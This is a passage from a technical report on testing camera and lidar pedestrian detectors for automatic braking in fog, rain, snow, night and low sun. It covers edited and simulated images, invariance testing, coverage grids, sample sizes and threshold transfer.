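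The model sometimes removed objects or produced unrealistic scenes, and Gurbindo and colleagues sorted these images out by hand. They edited 4,247 real photographs for each condition and discarded 30% of the fog images, 19% of the rain images, 11% of the snow images and 3% of the night images. A person sorting a test set this way may overlook an image in which the model has erased a pedestrian, and the test then wrongly counts a miss against the detector. The test becomes too easy if the person discards images in which the pedestrian is barely visible.

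Gurbindo and colleagues used the edited images for training, not testing. They trained Faster R-CNN and two sizes of YOLOv10, once on clear images only and once on the same total number of images, some clear and some edited. In one experiment, both the training images and the test weather came from the CARLA simulator. In the other, they trained on clear daytime photographs from BDD100K and edited versions of them, then tested on 250 real images each of fog, rain, snow and night from ACDC and 250 clear images from BDD100K. The table gives the mAP50 scores with and without edited images in the training data.

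| Test condition | Faster R-CNN, simulated | Faster R-CNN, real | YOLOv10 medium, simulated | YOLOv10 medium, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.881 → 0.838 | 0.635 → 0.728 | 0.536 → 0.550 | 0.375 → 0.372 |
| Fog | 0.635 → 0.781 | 0.429 → 0.449 | 0.395 → 0.493 | 0.255 → 0.256 |
| Night | 0.556 → 0.717 | 0.345 → 0.413 | 0.336 → 0.457 | 0.182 → 0.169 |
| Rain | 0.680 → 0.688 | 0.348 → 0.375 | 0.380 → 0.435 | 0.192 → 0.182 |
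| Snow | Not tested | 0.413 → 0.435 | Not tested | 0.224 → 0.215 |

On images of real weather, Faster R-CNN improved in every condition, but most on clear images. By Gurbindo and colleagues' own figures, the gap between clear and bad weather widened in all four conditions, though they describe it as narrowing. In fog, it grew from 0.206 to 0.279. The edited images may simply have given the network more varied training data without teaching it much about fog.

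Faster R-CNN's score for detecting people rose from 0.415 to 0.500 at night and from 0.300 to 0.371 in rain, but hardly changed in fog. The medium YOLOv10 became slightly worse at detecting people in all five conditions. A developer could not have predicted from one detector's results how the other would respond.

The gains in fog were much larger in simulation than on real photographs. Faster R-CNN gained 0.146 in the simulator and 0.020 on real photographs, while the medium YOLOv10 gained 0.098 and 0.001. The two experiments used different training images, so the simulator's weather is not the only possible reason for the gap. Still, a team that tested only in CARLA would have believed it had largely solved its fog problem.

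### Full simulation

In a simulator, unlike in a test facility or an edited photograph, the car can drive towards a pedestrian in bad weather, brake too late and hit them, as often as the developers like. The simulator also supplies the exact position of every object, but its labels are not always correct. Gurbindo and colleagues had to remove "ghost boxes" that the CARLA simulator drew around objects hidden behind others. They also could not render snow in CARLA.

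Simulated weather is convincing only if the sensor model is also convincing. According to ROADVIEW's *REHEARSE*, the project recorded at both CARISSMA and PAVIN to build such models, because PAVIN offers heavier rain at short range and CARISSMA lighter rain over a longer distance. For a camera facing low sun, the model would have to include saturated pixels, the exposure control and light scattered by a dirty windscreen. A simulator that only draws a bright disc in the sky would omit most of what went wrong for the example car.

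### Virtual and physical testing in ISO/PAS 8800

Clause 12 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers verification and validation of the AI system. In ISO's August 2024 draft, it includes a subclause of about a page titled "Virtual testing vs physical testing". The free preview shows only the title, so the public cannot see whether the subclause limits the share of virtual tests or sets conditions for them. The binding requirements for test cases that Hawkins restates do not specify how much of the rain testing may be done in a simulator.

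There is no common specification for artificial rain either. Xia and colleagues report that an ISO working group is preparing test methods for perception sensors in bad weather, based on a draft standard for testing automotive lidars. For now, each developer has to justify its own mix of test data sources.

### A credibility record for each source

The justification can be a short record kept with each set of test data. It should give the measured condition, a comparison with real data on the same detector, and the range in which the results are valid.

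| Source | Measured condition | Comparison with real data | Range of validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road recordings | Rain, visibility or sun angle during each drive | Not needed for realism, but a second sensor should check the labels | The roads, seasons and camera in the recordings |
| Facility | Rain and drop sizes, or visibility, along the line of sight | Natural weather of the same measured severity, at the same distances | The measured intensities and distances, usually with a stationary car |
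| Synthetic corruption | Formula, version and parameters | Real images with a similar measured visibility or rainfall | Effects that the formula includes |
| Generative editing | Model, instruction and discarded images, with contrast loss estimated afterwards | Real images of the same condition | Searching for weaknesses, until a comparison supports more |
| Full simulation | Simulator version, with its settings converted to physical units | A track test rebuilt in the simulator | Speeds, sensors and weather that the track test covered |

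The comparison could work as follows for the example car, with illustrative figures. The developers put a dummy in natural rain of about 10 mm/h, in artificial rain of the same measured intensity and in synthetic rain set to 10 mm/h. On average, the detector first reports the dummy at 33 metres in natural rain, 31 metres in artificial rain and 39 metres in synthetic rain. The artificial rain is slightly too hard, which is tolerable. The synthetic rain makes the detector look 6 metres better than it is. A pedestrian whom the detector reports at 28 metres in synthetic rain would appear to pass the 26-metre requirement, but in natural rain the report might come at about 22 metres, which is too late. The developers can still use the synthetic images to search for weaknesses, but a pass on them does not count as evidence that the requirement is met. (Regulators have rules of their own for accepting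 results from simulation.)

The range of validity for the facility tests might read: "Rain from 0 to 17 mm/h as measured, distances up to 50 metres, stationary car, dry windscreen, no spray." If the detector's input space includes heavier rain or a wet windscreen, the developers need another source of test data for those conditions. They also have to repeat the comparison after retraining, because the retrained network may respond differently to the same artificial rain.

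## Testing whether detections stay the same when conditions change

In an invariance test, testers change one attribute of a scene that should not matter, such as by adding a light drizzle, and check that the detector's output stays the same within a tolerance. Developers can create the pair of scenes by adding synthetic rain to a clear recording, which keeps every pedestrian in the same place. Patel and colleagues list inconsistent behaviour on similar inputs among the weaknesses of machine learning that can put people at risk.

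The idea comes from metamorphic testing, a family of software engineering methods. Testers often don't know the correct output for a new input, but they may know how two outputs should relate. For example, they can check that a program's sine of −0.73 is the negative of its sine of 0.73 without looking up either value. Similarly, they can check whether a detector still reports a pedestrian in a rainy image that it found in the clear one, without labeling the rainy image.

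### The steps of an invariance test

For the example car, a test for light rain could go as follows.

1. Choose one attribute and its range, here rain of up to 2 mm/h with a dry windscreen.
2. State the expected relation. In rain this light, the detector should report the same pedestrians in the same places.
3. Make pairs that differ only in that attribute. On a test track, the dummy stays where it is while the testers turn on the sprinklers, and they discard the pair if a cloud has covered the sun in the meantime.
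4. Fix the tolerance before running the detector.
5. Run the detector on both versions with the settings it will have in the car, and compare the outputs.
6. Examine every pair in which the output changed, and find out why.

Step 3 is difficult because the sprinklers may also wet the road, in which case a lost detection could come from the drops in the air or from reflections on the asphalt.

The tolerance from step 4 can serve as the pass/fail criterion that ISO/PAS 8800 requires. ISO's August 2024 draft has a subclause titled "Methods for testing the AI component", but the title doesn't show whether the methods include invariance tests.

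### Class, box and distance

Let x be the clear image and τ(x) the rainy version. Suppose the detector reports an object in x with class c, box B and estimated distance d. Its output for τ(x) must then contain a detection with class c′, box B′ and distance d′ such that

c′ = c,

|B ∩ B′| / |B ∪ B′| ≥ θ, and

−δ₁ ≤ d′ − d ≤ δ₂.

The second line is the overlap of the two boxes, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. It depends heavily on the size of the pedestrian in the image. If a box of 40 by 100 pixels shifts sideways by 5 pixels, the overlap is 78%. For a distant pedestrian whose box measures 10 by 25 pixels, the same shift reduces the overlap to 33%. A single value of θ is therefore much stricter for distant pedestrians, so developers may want to set θ by box size.

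The distance needs two tolerances because overestimating it is more dangerous than underestimating it. If the car places a pedestrian 2 metres too far away, it starts braking 2 metres too late, whereas placing them 2 metres too close makes it brake early, which is a nuisance but rarely causes a collision. For example, the developers could allow underestimates of up to 2 metres (δ₁) and overestimates of up to 1 metre (δ₂), provided that the required detection distance includes that extra metre.

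The relation also has to hold from the rainy image to the clear one. Otherwise a detector could pass by reporting pedestrians everywhere. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a detector whose confidence threshold was set on clear days to miss at most 20% of objects missed 28% to 36% at night. Lower thresholds brought the misses back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. That change would have improved the result on a test that checked only for lost objects.

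For some changes, the output should differ by a known amount. If a bent bracket turns the camera by one degree, every box should shift by one degree, and a pedestrian 19 metres away should appear about 33 centimetres to the side. An unchanged box would be the error. The general form of the relation is

p(f(x)) = g(p(x)),

where p is the program, f the change to the input and g the expected change to the output. Invariance is the special case in which g changes nothing.

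Candidate relations are easy to find. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025) lists some that ChatGPT proposed for vehicle perception, including the rules that changing the brightness should not significantly change which objects are detected and that the detector should still find partly hidden objects. These are sensible starting points, but they don't specify how large a change they cover. "Partly hidden" could describe a pedestrian with one hand behind a lamp post or one with only a foot visible.

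### DeepTest and DeepRoad

The method reached cars through two studies of steering networks. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, altered camera images in nine ways, including fog and rain effects from Photoshop filters. They ran the images through three neural networks that had done well in a public competition to predict steering angles. The angle should hardly change, because rain does not bend the road. They counted an error when

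(s − s′)² > λ·MSE,

where s is the human driver's steering angle, s′ is the network's output for the altered image, MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and λ sets the tolerance.

With λ = 5, they counted 6,339 errors, including 4,448 in fog and 741 in rain. They checked the reported errors by hand and judged only 130 to be false alarms. The Rambo network produced 4,112 of the fog errors and the Chauffeur network produced 650 of the rain errors, so a weakness in one network is poor evidence that another shares it.

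The counts depend strongly on the tolerance. In rain, Tian and colleagues' method reports 6,133 errors at λ = 1 but 63 at λ = 10. The tolerance also rises with the network's own error, so a less accurate network gets a more lenient test. The outputs run from −1 to 1 for steering angles of up to 25 degrees either way. For Chauffeur, with a mean squared error of 0.06, λ = 5 allows a deviation of √(5 × 0.06) ≈ 0.55, or about 14 degrees. For the third network, Epoch, with an error of 0.10, it allows about 18 degrees. For the example car, it makes more sense to derive the tolerance from the braking distance, which does not grow when the detector gets worse.

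Tian and colleagues also retrained the Epoch network on altered images. Its error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. But the test images were made from the same drive and with the same filters as the new training images, so the network may have learned to handle the filters and learned little about weather.

*DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replaced the filters with a generative network trained on YouTube videos to add snow and heavy rain. DeepRoad compared the driving network's steering angles for the original and altered images, without using the human driver's angle, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the angles differed by more than a fixed number of degrees. The table gives the counts for rain.

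| Network | More than 10° | More than 20° | More than 30° | More than 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Rwightman has 656 inconsistencies or none, depending on the tolerance. Anyone free to choose it after seeing the results could make this network pass.

In Autumn's row, every change of more than 10 degrees was also more than 40 degrees, which does not look like a gradual loss of vision. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network performs worse because it uses no earlier images. Another possible explanation is flicker. Autumn works from optical flow, the apparent motion between successive images, and a generator that edits each image separately can create false motion. If that happened here, the test measured a side effect of the editing, an example of the realism problem that affects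 all altered images.

*AutoMT* (2025) edits one image and then uses a video model trained on driving data to generate a consistent sequence, rather than editing each image separately. Language-model agents choose a metamorphic relation that suits the time of day, weather, road type and objects in the scene. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) tests a steering network by using the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to vary scenes from simulator drives in fog, rain and snow, by day and at night. Both methods produce better test pairs than a Photoshop filter, but testers still have to decide what should stay the same, and that decision is different for pedestrian braking than for steering angle.

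### When 96.5% agreement is not good enough

Comparing a network's outputs for the same scene under two conditions avoids the work of labelling, but a network that steers into the kerb under both conditions still passes. A detector that misses the same pedestrian under both also passes, which can hide a good part of the risk.

Suppose the developers test an early version of the detector on 1,000 different pedestrians, each 26 metres away, once in a clear image and once in the same image with added rain. They have labels, so they know that every pedestrian is really there. All the figures are illustrative.

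| | Detected in rain | Missed in rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected in clear image | 950 | 30 | 980 |
| Missed in clear image | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 955 | 45 | 1,000 |

The two outputs agree for 950 + 15 = 965 pedestrians, or 96.5%. The detector would therefore pass a test that required 95% agreement, even though rain more than doubles its miss rate, from 2.0% to 4.5%.

Agreement does not distinguish new misses from new detections. If 18 of the 35 changed cases had gone from detected to missed and 17 from missed to detected, agreement would still be 96.5%, but the miss rate would only rise from 3.2% to 3.3%.

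McNemar's test looks at the changed cases alone. If rain made no difference, each of the 35 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 5 to 30 is

p = 2 × Σₖ₌₀⁵ C(35, k) / 2³⁵ ≈ 0.00002,

where C(35, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 35. Chance is a very poor explanation for the difference.

Pairing makes the test more sensitive. If the 20 and 45 misses had come from two separate groups of 1,000 pedestrians, an ordinary comparison would give weaker evidence (p ≈ 0.002), because the groups might also differ in clothing or background. Mahin and colleagues could not pair their images because the clear and bad-weather ones came from different datasets. They could measure how much worse a detector scored in rain, but could not identify which pedestrians it missed because of the rain.

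McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 1,000 pairs were 20 frames each of 50 pedestrians, p would be far too small. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on the limit on the miss rate, not on p, since with enough pairs even a trivial difference becomes significant. The miss rate exceeds the limit of 3 in 1,000 encounters by a factor of 15 in rain and almost 7 in clear weather, so improving this version's performance in rain would not be enough to meet the requirement.

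The 15 pedestrians missed in both versions are a third of all the misses in rain, and an invariance test without labels would not flag any of them. Even a detector that never reports anyone would reach 100% agreement. Tian and colleagues' comparison with the human driver's angle protects against this, but Zhang and colleagues' does not. Invariance tests on unlabelled images still take little effort and can reveal weaknesses, but a pass should count for little until someone has measured the miss rate.

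The developers then look at the 30 pedestrians lost in rain. If 18 of them wear dark clothes, but only a quarter of all 1,000 pedestrians do, the next training images should probably show people in dark clothes in rain. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) automates part of this search. The method uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to describe each pedestrian by attributes chosen in advance, and then looks for attributes associated with poor detection. It leaves out pedestrians who cover few pixels, because neither CLIP nor a human can describe them reliably. If the car has to detect people at 26 metres, the developers should check that this filter does not remove pedestrians at that distance.

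The five pedestrians detected only in rain are also worth examining. The detector's confidence scores for them may have been close to the threshold, or the added rain may have left a visible edge around them.

### When the output should change

An invariance test suits drizzle, which removes almost nothing from the image, but it is the wrong test for dense fog because the detector's confidence should change. A well-calibrated confidence is the probability that a pedestrian is there. As fog removes the information that distinguishes a pedestrian from an empty street, that probability should fall towards the share of such scenes that contain a pedestrian. If this share is 2%, a detector that still reports a pedestrian with 90% confidence has made an error, even if a pedestrian is there.

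Such a result has several possible causes. For example, the detector may have learned to associate crossings with people, or the fog may be thinner than its label indicates, as may have happened in Fadl and colleagues' test hall. A simple check is to run the same scene and fog without the pedestrian. If the detector still reports one, it is responding to the background.

Overconfidence in bad conditions is common enough to test for. In Mahin and colleagues' experiment, the average gap between DETR's confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night. In every object class, at most 35% of its night-time detections were correct, so a gap of 0.58 almost certainly means its confidence was too high.

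The expected relation therefore has to fit the change. For the example car, the list could look like this.

| Change | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Drizzle, dry windscreen | Same pedestrians, boxes and distances |
| Road wet after rain | Same output, but the car now needs it at 26 m, not 19 m |
| Camera turned by one degree | Every box shifts by one degree |
| Fog thickening from 500 to 50 m visibility | Confidence falls, and the miss rate stays within its limit down to a stated visibility |
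| Sun sinking from 10 to 0 degrees | The same, down to a stated sun angle |

### Severity sweeps

For fog and low sun, the developers need a severity sweep, in which they raise one condition's severity in steps and record where performance falls below its target. A sweep for fog on a dry road could give these illustrative results for pedestrians 19 metres away.

| Visibility | Contrast left at 19 m | Miss rate |
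|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 89% | 0.05% |
| 200 m | 75% | 0.08% |
| 100 m | 57% | 0.2% |
| 75 m | 47% | 0.9% |
| 50 m | 32% | 6% |

The detector crosses its limit of 0.3% somewhere between 100 and 75 metres of visibility. The developers can add steps in that range or limit their claim for the detector to visibility of 100 metres or more. Spacing the steps by contrast helps, because contrast falls by only about 2 percentage points from 500 to 400 metres but by 15 from 75 to 50 metres.

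If the team tested only at 500 and 50 metres, a straight line between the two results would predict a miss rate of about 5% at 100 metres. The true rate is 0.2%, so the team might switch the function off in fog it can handle. Interpolation can also make a detector look better than it is. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) found that drone detection worsened most steeply in light to moderate fog. In evenly spread fog, the detector's score fell from 0.492 at the lowest setting to 0.114 at the highest, with most of the decline at the lower settings. A straight line between clear air and thick fog would have overestimated the detector's performance in the fog it is most likely to meet.

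In the same study, fog made the detector miss drones, but the boxes for the drones it still found overlapped the labels by about 75% at every fog level. A test that compares only the boxes present in both images would therefore not have revealed the lost detections.

Each step also needs to be measurably harder than the last. *AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding people from the air in search and rescue, pairs most of its image alterations with a statistic, such as contrast, that must rise or fall steadily across three severity levels. This did not work for rain streaks, which add edges to the image while the accompanying blur removes them, so the benchmark defines rain severity by the generator's settings and a visual check. Developers who use such images cannot call the third level "heavy rain" without comparing it with real rain. Newer editing tools such as *WeatherEdit* (2025),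 which lets users control the severity of fog, rain and snow, need the same comparison with real weather.

Conditions that reduce contrast equally can still differ in how difficult they make detection. In *AegisBench*, smoke and dust at the highest level reduced contrast to almost the same value (0.0475 and 0.0489), but the same detector found 39% of the people under one and 6% under the other. A sweep for fog therefore cannot replace one for dust or spray, even if the images look equally grey.

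The benchmark derives every random element, such as the position of a streak, from the image's name and the settings, so anyone can regenerate identical test images. This is worth copying because the developers will want to repeat the sweep after each retraining and be sure that only the detector has changed.

### Covering combinations of conditions

A sweep varies one condition, but several can change at once on the road, so testers need to measure how many combinations they have tried. Manufacturers often cite the number of simulated miles, but *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that this figure has no technical value unless coverage criteria show which roads, traffic and weather those miles included.

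Situation coverage is one such criterion. Testers divide the conditions into a grid and count the cells they have tested. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) describes metrics that record which situations a simulation has covered and how often it has generated each. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) uses a small grid with four yes-or-no factors (a door to pass, an obstacle, a human, another robot), which makes 2⁴ = 16 situations, each with an estimated probability of collision.

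For the example car, a grid could combine rain (none, light, heavy), lighting (day, night, low sun), road (dry, wet) and lens (clean, drops, dirt). That makes 54 cells, or 36 after removing those with rain on a dry road. If the developers have no recordings of low sun with drops or dirt on the lens, they miss 8 of the 36 cells and cover 78%. If they weight the cells by how often they occur, coverage is above 97%, because low sun makes up only 3% of encounters. Both percentages are fairly high, but the untested cells are those in which scattered sunlight is most likely to hide a pedestrian. A list of the empty cells is more useful than either percentage because it identifies the missing conditions.

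In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) use the grid earlier in the process, to write the requirements. They start from a list of factors that can degrade a camera, such as misalignment, ageing, scratches, low light and an unstable power supply. Experts give each factor two or three states and note which factors occur together. Each row of the resulting grid completes a requirement of the form "at 50 metres from the crossing, the detector shall identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct position under the conditions in this row".

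This form is better than "the detector shall be robust" because every requirement includes the conditions for testing it. However, the proposal is a position paper, and its expert judgements are illustrative. Some of its states are also defined circularly. A "high" level of scratching is defined as one that impairs object detection, so a detector required to detect pedestrians behind such scratches must succeed where, by definition, it performs badly. Defining the level by a property of the scratch itself, such as the share of light it scatters, would avoid this.

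The main gap is in the combinations. Shahbeigi and colleagues sort the factors into five groups and combine them only within each group, which gives grids of 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows. That is 252 rows in total. Combining the groups with one another would give

72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24 ≈ 81 million.

The restriction is understandable because nobody can test 81 million situations. The 252 rows don't include a scratched lens facing the sun, because scratches are in the usage group while saturation and low light are in the environment group. Pairwise testing would cover that case with far fewer tests than testing every combination.

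The environment group consists of saturation, extreme temperature and low light, with no row for rain or fog. Shahbeigi and colleagues also leave out reflections that create ghost objects, as well as factors that only slow the camera down or make it drop images, because these do not alter the image. Slow or missing images still matter for a braking system. At 50 km/h, a car travels almost half a metre between images from a camera that takes 30 per second, so each lost image can delay braking by that distance.

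Even a full grid leaves a lot unexamined. Complete coverage is usually impractical, as *SCOUT* (2025) acknowledges, and a review of earlier work in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that common ways of choosing test parameters have no systematic method for deciding which coverage is meaningful. Some of the gaps are easy to see in the example car's grid:

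- Steam from a manhole is not an attribute, so no cell is missing when nobody tests it.
- All the images in the "heavy rain" cells may come from the lightest rain that counts as heavy.
- The exit of a tunnel at noon is a change from one cell to another, and the grid contains only the cells.
- A cell counts as covered even if the detector missed everyone in it.

To avoid hand-made grids, Tian and colleagues combined image alterations to raise neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that respond to at least one test image. In one part of Chauffeur, coverage rose from 46% with 100 original images to 88% with combined alterations. But in one part of Rambo, the same 100 images activated 97% of the neurons before anyone had added rain or fog. Neuron coverage can therefore be almost complete without any tests in bad weather, so it cannot replace the list of conditions.

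The grid also needs a minimum number of pedestrians per cell. Without this minimum, a cell with one pedestrian counts as much as a cell with 1,000, although detecting one pedestrian is almost no evidence that the miss rate is within the limit of 3 in 1,000.

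## How much data each condition needs

The number of pedestrians a test needs in each condition depends on the limit on the miss rate and on the risk of a wrong verdict that the developers accept. Suppose the detector misses a share a of the pedestrians in low sun, exactly at the limit. If the encounters are independent, the chance that it still detects all n pedestrians in the test is (1 − a)ⁿ. The developers want this chance to be at most d, the error probability:

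(1 − a)ⁿ ≤ d.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − a), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the zero-failure bound,

n ≥ ln(d) / ln(1 − a).

A detector with a higher miss rate is even less likely to pass. At 95% confidence, d is 5%, and n is close to 3/a when the limit a is small.

| Limit on the miss rate | Encounters without a miss, d = 5% | The same with d = 1.25% | Unselected encounters that yield the number for d = 5% in low sun |
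|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 437 | about 10,000 |
| 0.003 | 998 | 1,459 | about 33,000 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,380 | about 100,000 |

The numbers in the last column are averages, and they are so large because only 3% of the example car's encounters happen in low sun. With 10,000 encounters, the developers have almost an even chance of recording fewer than 299 in low sun, and they need about 11,000 to be 95% sure of having enough. The need for so many encounters is the main argument for deliberately driving towards the sun on winter afternoons. Testing the limit of 0.001 on the weighted total requires a separate 2,995 encounters in the normal mix of conditions, only about 90 of them in low sun.

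The 1.25% column splits the 5% error over four conditions. If the developers test each condition at 5% instead, the chance of at least one wrong pass can approach 20%. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) calls for such a split whenever a safety argument relies on several outcomes at once. The developers need the split if they switch the function off only in the conditions that fail, because each pass then keeps the function on in that condition regardless of the other results. If they release the function only when all four conditions pass, the split isn't strictly necessary, because the chance of releasing it despite a bad condition is still at most 5%.

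### What happens after a miss

A test that allows no misses often fails good detectors. Suppose the limit on the miss rate is 0.003 and the detector's true miss rate in low sun is 0.001. Its chance of getting through 998 encounters without a miss is 37%. Allowing five misses in about 3,500 encounters keeps the same 95% confidence and raises the detector's chance of passing to 86%. For a limit of 0.01, the test needs 473 encounters if one miss is allowed and 628 if two are allowed.

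A team has to choose the number of allowed misses before the test. If it starts counting again after each miss and stops at 299 successes in a row, it will eventually pass any detector that isn't very poor. With a true miss rate of exactly 1%, passing takes about 1,900 encounters on average. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, warn against such optional stopping and mention sequential tests, which have stopping rules fixed in advance, as a legitimate way to decide during data collection.

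Retraining creates a similar problem. If each new version has a miss rate at the limit and a 5% chance of passing on fresh data, a team that tests 14 versions has about an even chance that at least one passes. So 95% confidence does not mean that a detector that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough.

### Kilometres or encounters

ISO 21448 contains the same calculation for distance. According to Betschinske and colleagues, Annex C.3 derives the distance that a car has to drive without a hazardous event as

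τ = −ln(d) / A,

where A is the acceptable number of events per kilometre. With the criterion used earlier, one event per million kilometres, the car has to drive 3.0 million kilometres for 95% confidence. At the 67% confidence that Betschinske and colleagues report for ISO's example, 1.1 million would be enough. The formula assumes that events are independent and occur at a constant average rate. Low sun makes the second assumption doubtful for any test that ends before winter.

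Annex C.6.3.2 reduces the distance by splitting the event in two:

rate of late braking = rate of critical encounters × probability of a miss in such an encounter.

The developers can estimate the two factors from different data and divide the error probability between them. Suppose they assign 2.5% to each and can show that critical encounters, in which only the automatic brake can save the pedestrian, happen at most once per 1,000 kilometres. The detector then has to find 3,688 pedestrians without a miss, and these can include pedestrians for whom the driver brakes in time. If the car meets such a pedestrian every 10 kilometres (again an illustrative figure), the detector test takes about 37,000 kilometres instead of 3 million.

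The calculation assumes that the detector performs equally well in both kinds of encounter. This is doubtful in low sun, which can dazzle the driver as well as the detector. Testing each condition separately removes part of this problem. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, also object that such frequencies can depend on the system itself. For example, drivers who trust the brake may pay less attention, which would make critical encounters more common than before the car had it.

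Recording the distance at which the detector reports each pedestrian, not just whether the report came in time, can also reduce the data needed. Extreme value analysis fits a curve to the smallest margins and extrapolates to the rare cases in which the margin is negative and the report comes too late. Betschinske and colleagues consider the method promising but report that the results depend heavily on the choice of measure. Extrapolating from one kind of weather to another seems risky, because margins on clear days contain no information about what happens when the sun saturates the pixels.

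Bayesian statistics can also shorten the test, but the reduction is sometimes unjustified. The method starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses what the developers believe about the event rate before the test. A flat prior gives the same 3.0 million kilometres as the formula above. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, gives 1.9 million because it puts more weight on rates near zero, even though the car and the evidence are the same. Betschinske and colleagues therefore recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to include earlier knowledge. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) compares classical and Bayesian calculations for fatality rates, and the distance required is prohibitive with all of them.

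### Why a thousand frames are not a thousand tests

At 50 km/h, the example car takes about 1.5 seconds to get from 40 metres to 19 metres from a pedestrian. A camera recording 30 images per second takes 45 images in that time. Because they all show the same coat against the same sky, a detector that misses the pedestrian in one image will probably miss them in the next. The 45 images therefore count as one encounter. If each image were counted separately, seven pedestrians would count as more than 299 encounters.

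Encounters on the same drive are not fully independent either. They share the sun's height, the haze and the dust on the windscreen. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of encounters, m the number per drive and ρ the correlation between the results of two encounters on the same drive. With 300 encounters from 10 drives and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 300/6.8, or about 44. The difficulty is that a test without misses provides no way to estimate ρ, because every result is the same. The developers then have to justify a value from other data or count each drive as one unit.

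Counting drives instead of encounters raises the total. For a limit of 0.01, the example car needs 299 low-sun drives without a miss. If each drive has five encounters, that is about 1,500 low-sun encounters. Collecting them in unselected driving would take about 50,000 encounters, instead of 10,000. For the limit of 0.003, the car needs 998 drives. Test-track recordings don't reduce the number needed, because 299 passes of the same dummy on one afternoon are much closer to one unit than to 299.

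Even drives can be too small a unit for counting independent data. Ten drives through one city on the same afternoon share the weather, and a thousand drives with one car share a windscreen. If the claim covers scratched or dusty windscreens, the developers need data from many windscreens as well as many drives.

### A threshold moved from clear weather into rain

Patel and Jung show how much the choice of unit matters. They studied lidar detectors for cars. Each detector is an ensemble of four separately trained PointPillars networks, a common type of network for lidar data. A detection is uncertain when the four networks disagree about its box or have low confidence that a car is there, and the system rejects detections above an uncertainty threshold. The performance target limits the share of wrong detections among those the system accepts, averaged over frames, whereas the example car's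 target limits misses.

They chose a threshold on data from one condition using a method called Learn then Test, which guarantees with 95% probability that the threshold meets the limit on similar data. They then used the same threshold in another condition and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections there. The test has three outcomes:

- The target is applicable if the whole interval is at or below the limit.
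- It is not applicable if the whole interval is above the limit.
- It is not determined if the interval includes values on both sides.

(If even the strictest threshold fails in the first condition, there is nothing to transfer.)

Suppose the example car's limit is a miss rate of 0.01. If the detector misses none of 150 pedestrians in low sun, the result is "not determined", because a miss rate of almost 2% would still be plausible. Three misses among the first 20 pedestrians would be enough for "not applicable", because a detector at the limit would miss that many in only about one in 1,000 such tests. Finding a serious weakness can therefore take much less data than showing that there is none.

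Patel and Jung tested transfers between near and far distances, between clear weather and rain, and between two datasets, nuScenes and the older KITTI. They set target limits of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 in advance and added 0.05 and 0.1 as exploratory limits. With two uncertainty measures and five random splits of the data, this produced 240 outcomes.

When counted in frames, 168 of the 240 were either applicable or not applicable. At the limit of 0.01, no transfer into rain failed, but one transfer from near to far distance failed in one of the five divisions, and one from far to near failed in three. At the exploratory limit of 0.1, transfers into far distance and into rain failed in at least four divisions for at least one uncertainty measure, while transfers in the opposite directions always passed.

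When the data were counted in recorded sequences, only five of the 240 outcomes were clear, all of them passes on nuScenes at the limit of 0.1. Neither dataset was large enough for any of the target limits. A limit of 0.01 requires at least 299 independent sequences to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it, because the test allows only a 2.5% error on each side. The nuScenes validation set has 150 sequences, and the KITTI set has 45. Only 24 of the nuScenes sequences are in daylight rain, and at most 12 of them were available for each step. Twelve sequences without an error can exclude only error rates above about 22%, which is too high a bound for a safety target.

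The 24 rain sequences contain 968 frames, so counting frames makes the data look about 40 times as large. Patel and Jung treat the sequence as the right unit unless someone shows that the frames are independent. They report that ISO/PAS 8800 gives nearly identical frames in the training and test data as an example of a lack of independence. When they kept whole sequences together but still counted frames, the transfers that had failed in at least four divisions failed again. Leakage between the two parts of the data is therefore unlikely to explain the failures, but the stated error probability still does not hold.

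### Why the separation score looked fine in rain

Developers often judge an uncertainty measure by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the measure assigns more uncertainty to a randomly chosen wrong detection than to a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In Patel and Jung's experiment, rain did not reduce the AUROC.

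| Threshold chosen in clear weather for a limit of 0.1 | Clear | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.844 | 0.856 |
| Wrong detections before rejection | 33% | 42% |
| Wrong detections among all accepted ones | 12% | 17% |
| Wrong detections among accepted ones, averaged over frames | 9% | 17% |

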